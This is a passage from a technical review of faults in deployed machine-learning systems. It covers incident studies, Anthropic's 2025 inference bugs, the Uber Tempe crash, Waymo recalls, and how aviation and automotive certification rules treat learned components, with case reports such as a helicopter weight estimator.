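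The faults reported online differed greatly from those reported in interviews. The most common fault online was an array of numbers with the wrong shape for the next operation, which usually stops the program. The most common in interviews was missing preprocessing, such as failing to rescale inputs. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times, but it never came up in the online sources. One interviewee, who often answers questions on Stack Overflow, called that site and professional work "completely different worlds". Diagnosis tools tested mainly on Stack Overflow programs may therefore perform worse on professional code.

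Humbatova and colleagues then asked 21 other developers about 15 groups of faults. Nearly all (95%) had had problems with training data, and most of those developers said the problems were critical and took a lot of effort to fix. Only 43% had chosen a wrong activation function, and none of those developers considered the mistake critical. Yet UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis recommended a new activation function for most of the programs in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

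### Incidents in AI services

The catalogue mostly covers faults that developers encountered while building networks. Cloud companies also record incidents, which are events that disrupt a running service. Two studies used Microsoft's incident records, and a third used problems people reported when running open models on their own computers.

| | Generative AI services, 2020–2024 | Model serving, April–June 2025 | Open models, up to April 2025 |
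|---|---|---|---|
| Failures analysed for causes | High-severity incidents, number withheld | 156 high-severity incidents | 705 user reports |
| Most common causes | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code 21.5% | Inference engine 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% | Software environment and hardware 45%, user configuration 26%, software defects 14% |
| Detected automatically | 61.7% | 74% | None |
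| Time to mitigate | 72% longer than for other cloud services | Three quarters within 32 hours in April, 49 in May | – |

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated detection rates from hundreds of thousands of incidents. People, rather than monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Typical monitors track measures such as processor load and the share of failed requests, which look normal when a model returns nonsense, so it was often users who reported invalid answers. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%. Part of the difference may be because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

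Invalid answers were the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents. The rest involved slow or unavailable services and failed deployments. Diagnosis was difficult because the same symptom can have very different causes. For example, a worn-out graphics processor, a bug or a wrong setting can all produce gibberish.

Engineers often restored the service without repairing the fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% ended with a code change. Returning to an earlier version resolved 15.2%, and 19.7% cleared up by themselves. This makes sense when customers are waiting, but it makes a short time to mitigate weak evidence that engineers understood the fault quickly.

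*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 incidents in systems that run trained models for customers. Most arose in the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and computes its answers. The engine typically took too long or ran out of computing resources. Misconfigured models produced invalid output in only about five incidents.

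Monitors detected 115 incidents before customers reported them, but the response was much less automated. Engineers used partly automated restarts or rerouting in 21 cases, wrote an urgent fix in 44, and added capacity by hand in 15. In 75 cases they only watched, usually because the problem was temporary. One repair addressed long requests that timed out at the front end before the model finished its answer. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% to 0.47% after engineers began sending answers in pieces and took similar measures.

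Ranganathan and colleagues looked only at severe incidents, and a timeout is much easier to detect automatically than a bad answer, so the 74% detection rate does not show that monitoring has improved since the earlier study.

### What users of open models report

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 confirmed failures drawn from 5,302 GitHub reports about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. The program crashed in 61% of these failures and produced wrong or meaningless output in 34%.

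The most common single cause was a library in the wrong version, with 151 cases. Even when the output was wrong, the fault usually lay outside the model. Of the 239 wrong-output failures, 67 came from incompatible software, 63 from wrong settings, and 41 from the code that splits text into tokens and marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This last group caused only 10 of the 431 crashes, so an engineer who sees garbled text from a program that otherwise runs well has good reason to check that code early.

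Yu and colleagues found fewer mistakes in building the network than older studies of neural networks did, because users now download a finished one. Many tools for diagnosing training programs therefore address a task these users no longer perform.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs, none of them in the models' weights.

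The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

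On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt Claude's choice of words. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was in a compiler, and an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and added the workaround. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that they considered the cause, and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Whether this happened depended on how many requests the chip processed together, which operations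 had run before, and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Misrouting may also have lowered scores too little to stand out from chance variation. If a healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points, while misrouting 0.8% of the questions could lower it by at most 0.8 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they depended on users to send examples.

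Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems, but half a year later users were again the first to notice a decline. Anthropic traced the complaints of spring 2026 to the bug that kept deleting Claude Code's reasoning and to two deliberate changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other told the model to keep its messages short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, but when engineers later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

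The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is encouraging evidence that language models can diagnose real faults, but Anthropic already knew which change to show them, and the test did not measure how often the models would flag harmless changes.

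### A fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, based on radar. Using lidar, which measures distances with laser light, it next labelled her an unknown object and then a vehicle, before alternating between the two for about a second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it changed the label to "bicycle".

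The classification errors would have mattered less if the surrounding software had handled them differently. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane, but it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a stationary object, or as traffic that would stay in the next lane. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

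The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about sudden braking after false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the severity of a crash. The system therefore sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently.

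The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres with the one-second delay. The fault was therefore in how the software interpreted the object, not in the brakes or the car's ability to detect it.

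The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, since she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, partly because its radar and the radar of Uber's driving system could interfere with each other.

Uber's fixes addressed almost every step that led to the crash. The new software keeps an object's past positions when its class changes, treats crossing the road anywhere as a possible goal for a pedestrian, and brakes immediately in an emergency. Volvo's system now stays on, and a second person rides in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

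That simulation shows that the repair works for one known failure. The only evidence about side effects is Uber's statement that false alarms did not increase at speeds of up to 25 miles per hour, which is slower than the car in Tempe had been travelling (about 45 miles per hour).

### Recalling a robotaxi's software

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must issue a recall, which means reporting the defect to the regulator NHTSA and offering a remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy can be a software update. Waymo filed a recall in May 2025 because its cars could hit barriers such as gates or chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 affected units, all with software older than the corrected version, which was released on 7 November 2024, six months before Waymo filed the report.

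A later recall shows how hard it can be to confirm a repair. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* begins on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. Waymo identified this event partly through its own monitoring. NHTSA, however, opened its investigation in October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

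Waymo's recall of 3,067 vehicles, announced in December 2025, covers software releases from 20 August up to the last one before 5 November. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, which would make it a regression. Carscoops reports that Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November.

The update did not end the problem. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the whole fleet had the new software, another incident with an Austin school bus led the NTSB to investigate. Being able to update thousands of cars within days is a great advantage over ordinary recalls, but it does not make showing that the new version works easier.

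### Field faults and research faults

Researchers often test their tools on faults they injected themselves. Humbatova and colleagues compared the injected faults from two earlier studies with their catalogue of 92 fault types and found matches for only six types. No type in the catalogue involves changing the weights after training, although researchers like to inject such faults because they don't require retraining the network. Jahangirova and colleagues later used the catalogue to classify the fixes in fault benchmarks.

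Tools that repair weights may still be useful for faults in the catalogue. Wrong labels and missing data, which developers consider the most serious problems, produce bad weights, and a tool can sometimes correct these without identifying the cause. But none of the Claude bugs was of this kind. The routing error, for example, sent requests to the wrong servers, and no proof about Claude's weights would have prevented that.

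The Uber crash is closer to the problems studied in research on whole systems. A closed-loop analysis with a table of classification errors, like the one for TaxiNet, might have exposed the danger of discarding past positions, but only if it included a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, a case Uber's designers had not included.

LongRCA Bench, a benchmark for tools that diagnose agent failures, excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, the most common cause of severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' study. An agent's developer does not know in advance which failures to exclude, so a diagnosis tool may attribute a server fault to the agent.

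### What incident records leave out

Trained models may fail more often than these records show. A false answer to a customer usually doesn't count as an incident, because people expect some errors. Neither Microsoft study has a category for badly trained weights. Chen and colleagues also describe cases in which a model returned unexpected content and engineers advised customers to change their prompts. The engineers recorded the customers' usage as the problem, though others might have blamed the model.

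Selection affects the other figures too. Both Microsoft studies analysed the causes of severe incidents only, and Chen and colleagues required a detailed explanation of the cause, which excludes faults that nobody understood. GitHub reports come from people who could not solve a problem alone and chose to report it. Nearly two thirds of Yu and colleagues' cases concern Qwen, but this may reflect how its users report problems rather than how often it fails.

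Most studies also assign each failure a single cause. When a failure had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. Under that rule, the Tempe crash might count as a perception failure, and the statistics would omit the discarded positions, the missing provision for pedestrians and the delayed braking.

Confidentiality makes the results hard to check. Microsoft did not allow Chen and colleagues to publish the number of incidents or the actual repair times, so they give an average repair time of 1.12 "time units", against 0.65 for other services, without saying how long a unit is. Ranganathan and colleagues could not share their raw data either.

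None of the three studies gives a failure rate, which requires the number of requests or hours of use as well as the number of failures. Chen and colleagues report that incidents rose almost tenfold after the release of GPT-4, but millions of new users arrived at the same time, so the service may have become more reliable per request. Similarly, the rate of Waymo's school-bus violations can't be calculated without the number of stopped buses its cars encountered.

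## What certification rules ask of learned components

The regulator has to accept an aircraft's safety-related software before it flies, so aviation rules spell out what evidence a developer needs before a product enters service. Waymo, by contrast, could fix a defect by sending new software to its cars and report the defect to its regulator six months later.

### How aviation certifies software today

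Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, from A to E. The aircraft software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

The table shows the other four levels. Its last column comes from *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Supervised learning uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning uses unlabelled ones.

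| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that tests must exercise | Learned components EASA would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every statement, branch and condition | None |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every statement and branch | None |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement | Supervised learning |
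| D | Minor | No minimum | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

For levels A to C, developers refine each requirement until a programmer can write the code from it without further information. They derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests execute. This measure, structural coverage, can reveal code that does not trace to any requirement.

Suppose a monitor stops a taxiing aircraft if the monitor is switched on and a restricted area is less than 21.4 metres away. One test in which both conditions are true runs the braking statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the aircraft does not brake. Level A needs three tests, which together show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

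The rules also cover development tools. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for that purpose.

### Where a trained network does not fit

The code that runs a network is fairly easy to certify because it consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and apply max(0, z), and DO-178C suits such code well. But the code could meet every DO-178C objective and still run a network that misclassifies grass as a runway.

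The first difficulty is with the detailed requirements, which must be specific enough for a programmer to write the code from them. For a network, they therefore have to include all the weights. If a developer declared the weights to be requirements, the code would trace to them perfectly. But the standard also requires a review of whether the detailed requirements correctly refine the general ones, and nobody can tell from a list of weights whether the network will "detect the sign in time".

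Structural coverage also loses its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network. In the two-neuron network with the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the input (0, 1) gives sums of 1 and −1, so this one test runs both branches of max(0, z). Yet it tries only one of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. Requiring a test for every combination would be stricter but infeasible, even for the small ACAS Xu networks.

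Level D avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require structural coverage or tracing from requirements to code. This helps explain why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to start with Level D functions that only advise the pilot.

### The W-shaped process

In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint industry committee compared existing standards with machine-learning practice and concluded that conventional methods are not sufficient by themselves. EASA keeps those methods for the system as a whole and adds a process called learning assurance for the learned component. In the usual V-model, engineers refine requirements on the way down and check the results on the way up. EASA's process is W-shaped because it goes down and up twice.

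On the first pass, engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component has to work, such as ranges of light, weather and camera blur. They collect and label data from that domain and divide it into three independent sets for training, comparing candidate models and final testing. Then they train the network and test it. On the second pass, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, run the test set again and integrate the network with the sensors. Finally, they check whether the data covered the whole domain.

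The second round of tests addresses differences between the network as verified and the network as implemented. Developers have to assess every difference between the computer used for verification and the one that runs the implemented network, including differences in their mathematical libraries. EASA also notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the specific characteristics of graphics processors.

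This process moves the gap in traceability but does not close it. Engineers can trace the running code to the trained network, and the network to a particular training run and data set, but they still have to rely on statistics to link the data to the requirement.

One statistical objective is much harder to meet than it sounds. EASA wants a numerical limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in operation. A classical result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than

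√((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

where N is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the family of networks. For d = 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, keeping the gap below one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion training images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

Developers can instead estimate the error rate from a separate test set, however complex the network is. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent images are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This method is far more practical, but it works only if the images represent what the aircraft will encounter.

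The guidance also calls for monitors that detect inputs outside the operational design domain, and for recordings that accident investigators can use. If developers cannot fully meet the assurance and explanation objectives, an extra layer of protection has to cover the remaining risk.

In a conventional system, an independent backup can justify a lower assurance level for the main component. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component, which seems to limit the credit developers can get for the backup controllers used in run-time assurance.

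### What part proofs can play

EASA calls formal methods a "promising" way to show that a network is robust in adverse conditions, but says they appear limited to local evaluations. It also suggests using optimisation tools, such as mixed-integer solvers, to find inputs that fool the network, and adding these inputs to the training data. This role is modest because a tool that only looks for counterexamples does not have to be sound.

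Proofs have a larger role after conversion, when developers must show that the network has kept its properties on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects this to require special methods, such as formal ones. Current verifiers are weakest at this task because most assume exact arithmetic. EASA and Collins Aerospace have also studied which formal methods could serve as evidence for the concept paper's objectives.

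A verifier may itself need qualification as a tool. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The same principle would favour verifiers that produce checkable proofs, because developers could qualify a small proof checker instead of the whole verifier. Qualifying a tool like NeuralSAT, which gave 94 wrong answers in the 2026 competition, would be much harder.

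### The unfinished standard

EASA's concept paper is non-binding guidance. Developers of ordinary aircraft software usually show compliance by following DO-178C, which regulators in Europe and the United States recognise. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing a counterpart for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

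The standard is late. A first ballot in spring 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in June 2027.

The first edition will cover aircraft and air traffic systems up to level C, which for air traffic software is one level higher than EASA accepted in 2024. It allows only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes components that keep learning in operation. The draft leaves out information security and human factors, and postpones reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to a second edition.

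These limits exclude much of what researchers study. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, normally has level B software. If regulators assigned the same level to ACAS Xu's networks, the classic test case for verifiers, those networks would fall outside both EASA's guidance and the new standard. EASA also postponed guidance on language models, so its 2024 guidance does not cover an agent like Codex.

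The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. This suggests that proofs will have a supporting role at most.

The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants evidence of six characteristics of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. The objection is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, and reviewers cannot tell whether a network is bad by reading its weights. Formal verification fits the FAA's approach well. For example, a robustness proof establishes a bound on how sensitive the finished network is around a given input.

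### Rules in preparation

EASA published its first proposal for binding rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. It sets general requirements for systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt these requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 but that EASA had not responded to them by September.

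In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present. In the meantime, EASA and the FAA decide on applications case by case. EASA uses special conditions based on its concept paper, while the FAA and each applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

EASA gives several reasons for its caution. It has little experience with learned components in operation, and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The components' performance depends on data and can change with operating conditions, and crews may trust a system too much or too little. EASA also acknowledges that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives.

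Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, worry mainly that the two regulators will ask for different evidence. Manufacturers would then have to certify the same product twice, and the cost could make learned components uneconomical. They propose joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of results. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in this, but the concern is reasonable because the FAA would not accept records of a good development process as sufficient evidence.

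### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, also grades functions by risk, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that misses a pedestrian may be working as its developers built it, so a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

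ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this framework to AI. It covers the life of a learned component, from requirements and data to monitoring on the road, and calls for a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles without a human driver, relies even more on argument. The company writes a safety case, which breaks the claim that the vehicle is safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The standard lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark and prescribes no test. A company can therefore combine proofs, failure statistics and backup controllers as it sees fit. But the result depends heavily on how critically the assessors read the argument.

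U.S. federal law does not require compliance with any of these standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road.

### What a repair reopens

When developers change ordinary aircraft software, they trace which requirements and code the change affects and verify those parts again. This keeps the work of making small corrections manageable, but a network's weights cannot be separated into affected and unaffected parts in the same way.

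EASA's 2024 guidance lists which objectives apply again after four kinds of change to an approved system.

| Change | Data objectives | Learning objectives | Implementation objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | All | 12 of 15 | 10 of 11 |
| New task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | All | 15 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Newer version of the training software | Final check only | 15 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
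| New onboard computer | Final check only | None | 11 of 11 |

Two further checks confirm that verification is complete, and they apply after every change. Even moving a system to another airport means revisiting most of the work.

The list does not include repairing a weight, and its introductory note says that modifying earlier models is "not warranted". The closest case in the guidance is transfer learning, in which developers train an existing network further for a new task. All 15 learning objectives and all 11 implementation objectives then apply. Repairing a single weight would probably reopen about as many objectives.

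Engineers may also need new test data, because a test set is no longer independent once they use its failures to repair the network. Replacing the test set for Pai's sign detector would mean collecting about 26,400 images.

Fu and Li's patches and Vehicle's two-part proofs could support a narrower check, but a developer would still have to persuade the regulator to accept it.

Carmakers have more freedom. UL 4600 requires a company to re-examine the parts of its safety case that a change affects. In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must assess every software update and return to the approval authority if it affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. In the United States, a company can release an update immediately, as Waymo did after its cars passed stopped school buses.

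In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

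Suppose a network looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it with images from new types of scanner, provided that the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a set of test scans. If the network later fails on patients with metal implants, and the plan does not cover this, the manufacturer must submit a new application for any significant repair. Such plans therefore suit foreseeable improvements better than unexpected faults.

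A plan that measures only accuracy could accept a repair that introduces almost as many errors as it removes, as Editable Training's repair did. A better plan would also limit how many correct answers may become wrong.

The rule should also limit the number of attempts. If a version that is slightly too weak has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tries ten such versions on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

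## Case reports from engineering projects that aimed at certification

The FAA has already agreed on what evidence is required to approve one neural network for aircraft, which is part of Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function. The function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs far more computation. It has assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

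Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training and test results. The two sides then agreed on how Collins could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

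An issue paper does not authorise a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms, but the case supports that conclusion only for a function whose worst output is a bad suggestion the pilot can ignore. In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA by 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of that year.

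Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sees two realistic starting points. The first is low-criticality functions, for which black-box testing of the software may be enough. The second is functions with a few well-defined sensor inputs, for which engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour even at level A. The cruise-altitude function belongs to the first group.

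### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) was a joint study by EASA and Collins, published in April 2023. It examined a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, explain how the Collins team verified the network. The team turned requirements such as stability (a small disturbance of the input must not change the estimate much) and monotonicity into mathematical properties. The requirements apply to all inputs, but existing verifiers could not check them over that whole range, so the team checked them only near each point in the test data. They combined bound computations, which can prove a property,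 with simulations that search for counterexamples.

These neighbourhoods cover very little of the input space. Suppose an estimator reads 100 measurements, and each proof lets every measurement vary over a tenth of its range. One proof then covers 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of all possible inputs, and a million proofs still cover almost nothing. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because real bearings produce only a tiny part of those inputs. But the safety argument then depends on whether the test data resemble bearings in service, as it would with ordinary testing. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to calculate how far the local checks can miss a violation of the global property. Clavière's later talk, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presented a Collins method that bounds the error on unseen inputs by proof instead of statistics.

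EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several key objectives of its concept paper, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks. The study deliberately does not recommend a particular tool. Collins also contributed three networks of this kind to the verification competition, which was still using them in 2026.

### Weighing a helicopter with software

Helicopters have no onboard sensor for their own weight. Operators add up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic figures. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help operators decide when to replace mechanical parts.

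*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff. Its 350 inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, followed the draft standard ED-324 and assumed level C, the highest level the standard will cover.

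No known formula gives a helicopter's weight from its flight parameters, so the requirements are statistical. The mean error must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and it was 1.9% on 2,110 test samples. The team then drew 10,000 random resamples of these errors and concluded with 99% confidence that the true mean error is below 2%. This calculation treats the samples as independent, so the result is less certain than the stated 99% if many of them come from the same few helicopters.

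A limit on the mean also allows large individual errors. That may not matter much for wear on parts, which builds up over many flights, but a terrain warning depends on the weight at that moment.

The stability requirement is stricter as written. For any starting inputs, if every input changes by the smallest step the number format can represent, the output must change by less than 0.001. The team tested this on samples and calculated a statistical bound. With a verifier that could handle this network, the team might be able to replace that bound with a proof.

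The team did use a proof to rule out overflow, which occurs when a value becomes too large for its number format. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory c. At each step it computes

new c = f · c + i · g

where f, i and g depend on the current input and the previous output. In the original design, g came from a ReLU and had no fixed upper limit. Because each output feeds into the next step, the values could keep growing. The team replaced the activation functions with one that cuts every value off at 0 and 1. Each step can then add at most 1 to the memory, so c cannot exceed 25 after 25 steps. Simple interval bounds, though loose, were enough to show that the values inside the network fit the chosen formats.

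The design also makes it easier to retrain the network later, because the weights are in a data file that developers can manage separately from the code, as DO-178C permits. After retraining, engineers would have to redo the evidence about learning but not the evidence for the code, as long as the weights stay below a fixed total size.

The network needs a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, but the planned monitor uses unsupervised learning, which ED-324 does not cover. The team measured the network's running time but left finding the worst case to a full development project. The team also assumed the assurance level, and a real safety assessment could assign a different one.

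### Keeping the network the same on the aircraft

To rule out changes from rounding, Valot and colleagues required the weight estimator to give bit-for-bit the same output on the avionics processor as after training. On the test data, eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format met this requirement.

The ninth failed because its compiler used an instruction that computes x · y + z with one rounding instead of two. For example, with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. A stricter compiler setting restored the exact match.

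Exact replication is not always practical. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose an error budget as an alternative. If f is the true value, f₁ the trained network's output and f₂ the output on the aircraft, then

|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|

An earlier version of the weight estimator had a mean error of 0.053, against a limit of 0.07. The aircraft's version could therefore differ from the trained one by up to 0.017 without exceeding the limit. The team calculated this margin for eight measures of error and used the smallest, 0.008.

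On 4,288 test samples, the 32-bit version on an avionics processor differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007. A version in a standard 16-bit floating-point format also passed, with a largest difference of 0.003. A version in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, failed, with a largest difference of 0.02. Versions that used integers of 12 bits or fewer also failed.

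These are the largest differences the team observed, and other inputs could produce larger ones. Valot and colleagues suggest a sound proof of the margin as future research, and better verifiers could help.

In the same measurements, the earlier estimator's largest error was 0.55, ten times its mean error. The designers allowed errors of up to 1.0. In the later version, 0 stands for the empty helicopter and 1 for its maximum weight. If the earlier version used the same scale, no estimate between those weights could have had an error that exceeded the limit.

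### Gaps in the toolchain

A complete description of a network has to specify more than its formulas. Valot and colleagues add three levels of detail: number formats and overflow, the order of every operation, and how the processor stores and rounds intermediate results. The ONNX format covers the formulas with some gaps. It records number formats but does not define what happens when a result does not fit, such as 127 + 1 in 8-bit whole numbers.

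The available code generators could not translate the estimator's LSTM layers either. Engineers rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool whose code generator is qualified for avionics, and reviewed the result against the ONNX file. The resulting code is traceable, but a verifier that reads the ONNX file does not check the implementation that flies, so an error in the manual rebuild would not show up in the proof.

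Larger networks may need an accelerator, a chip designed for multiplying matrices. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, worked on VTA, an open-source design. Its original compiler, TVM, transforms a network so many times that engineers can hardly trace an instruction back to the layer it came from. The team wrote a simpler compiler that pads each matrix, cuts it into blocks and saves every intermediate result for inspection.

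VTA multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits, which avoids the rounding problems of floating-point sums. No product exceeds 2¹⁴ in size, so a sum of up to 131,071 products always fits and has the same value in any order. The network still loses precision when engineers convert its weights to 8 bits and when the chip reduces each layer's results to 8 bits.

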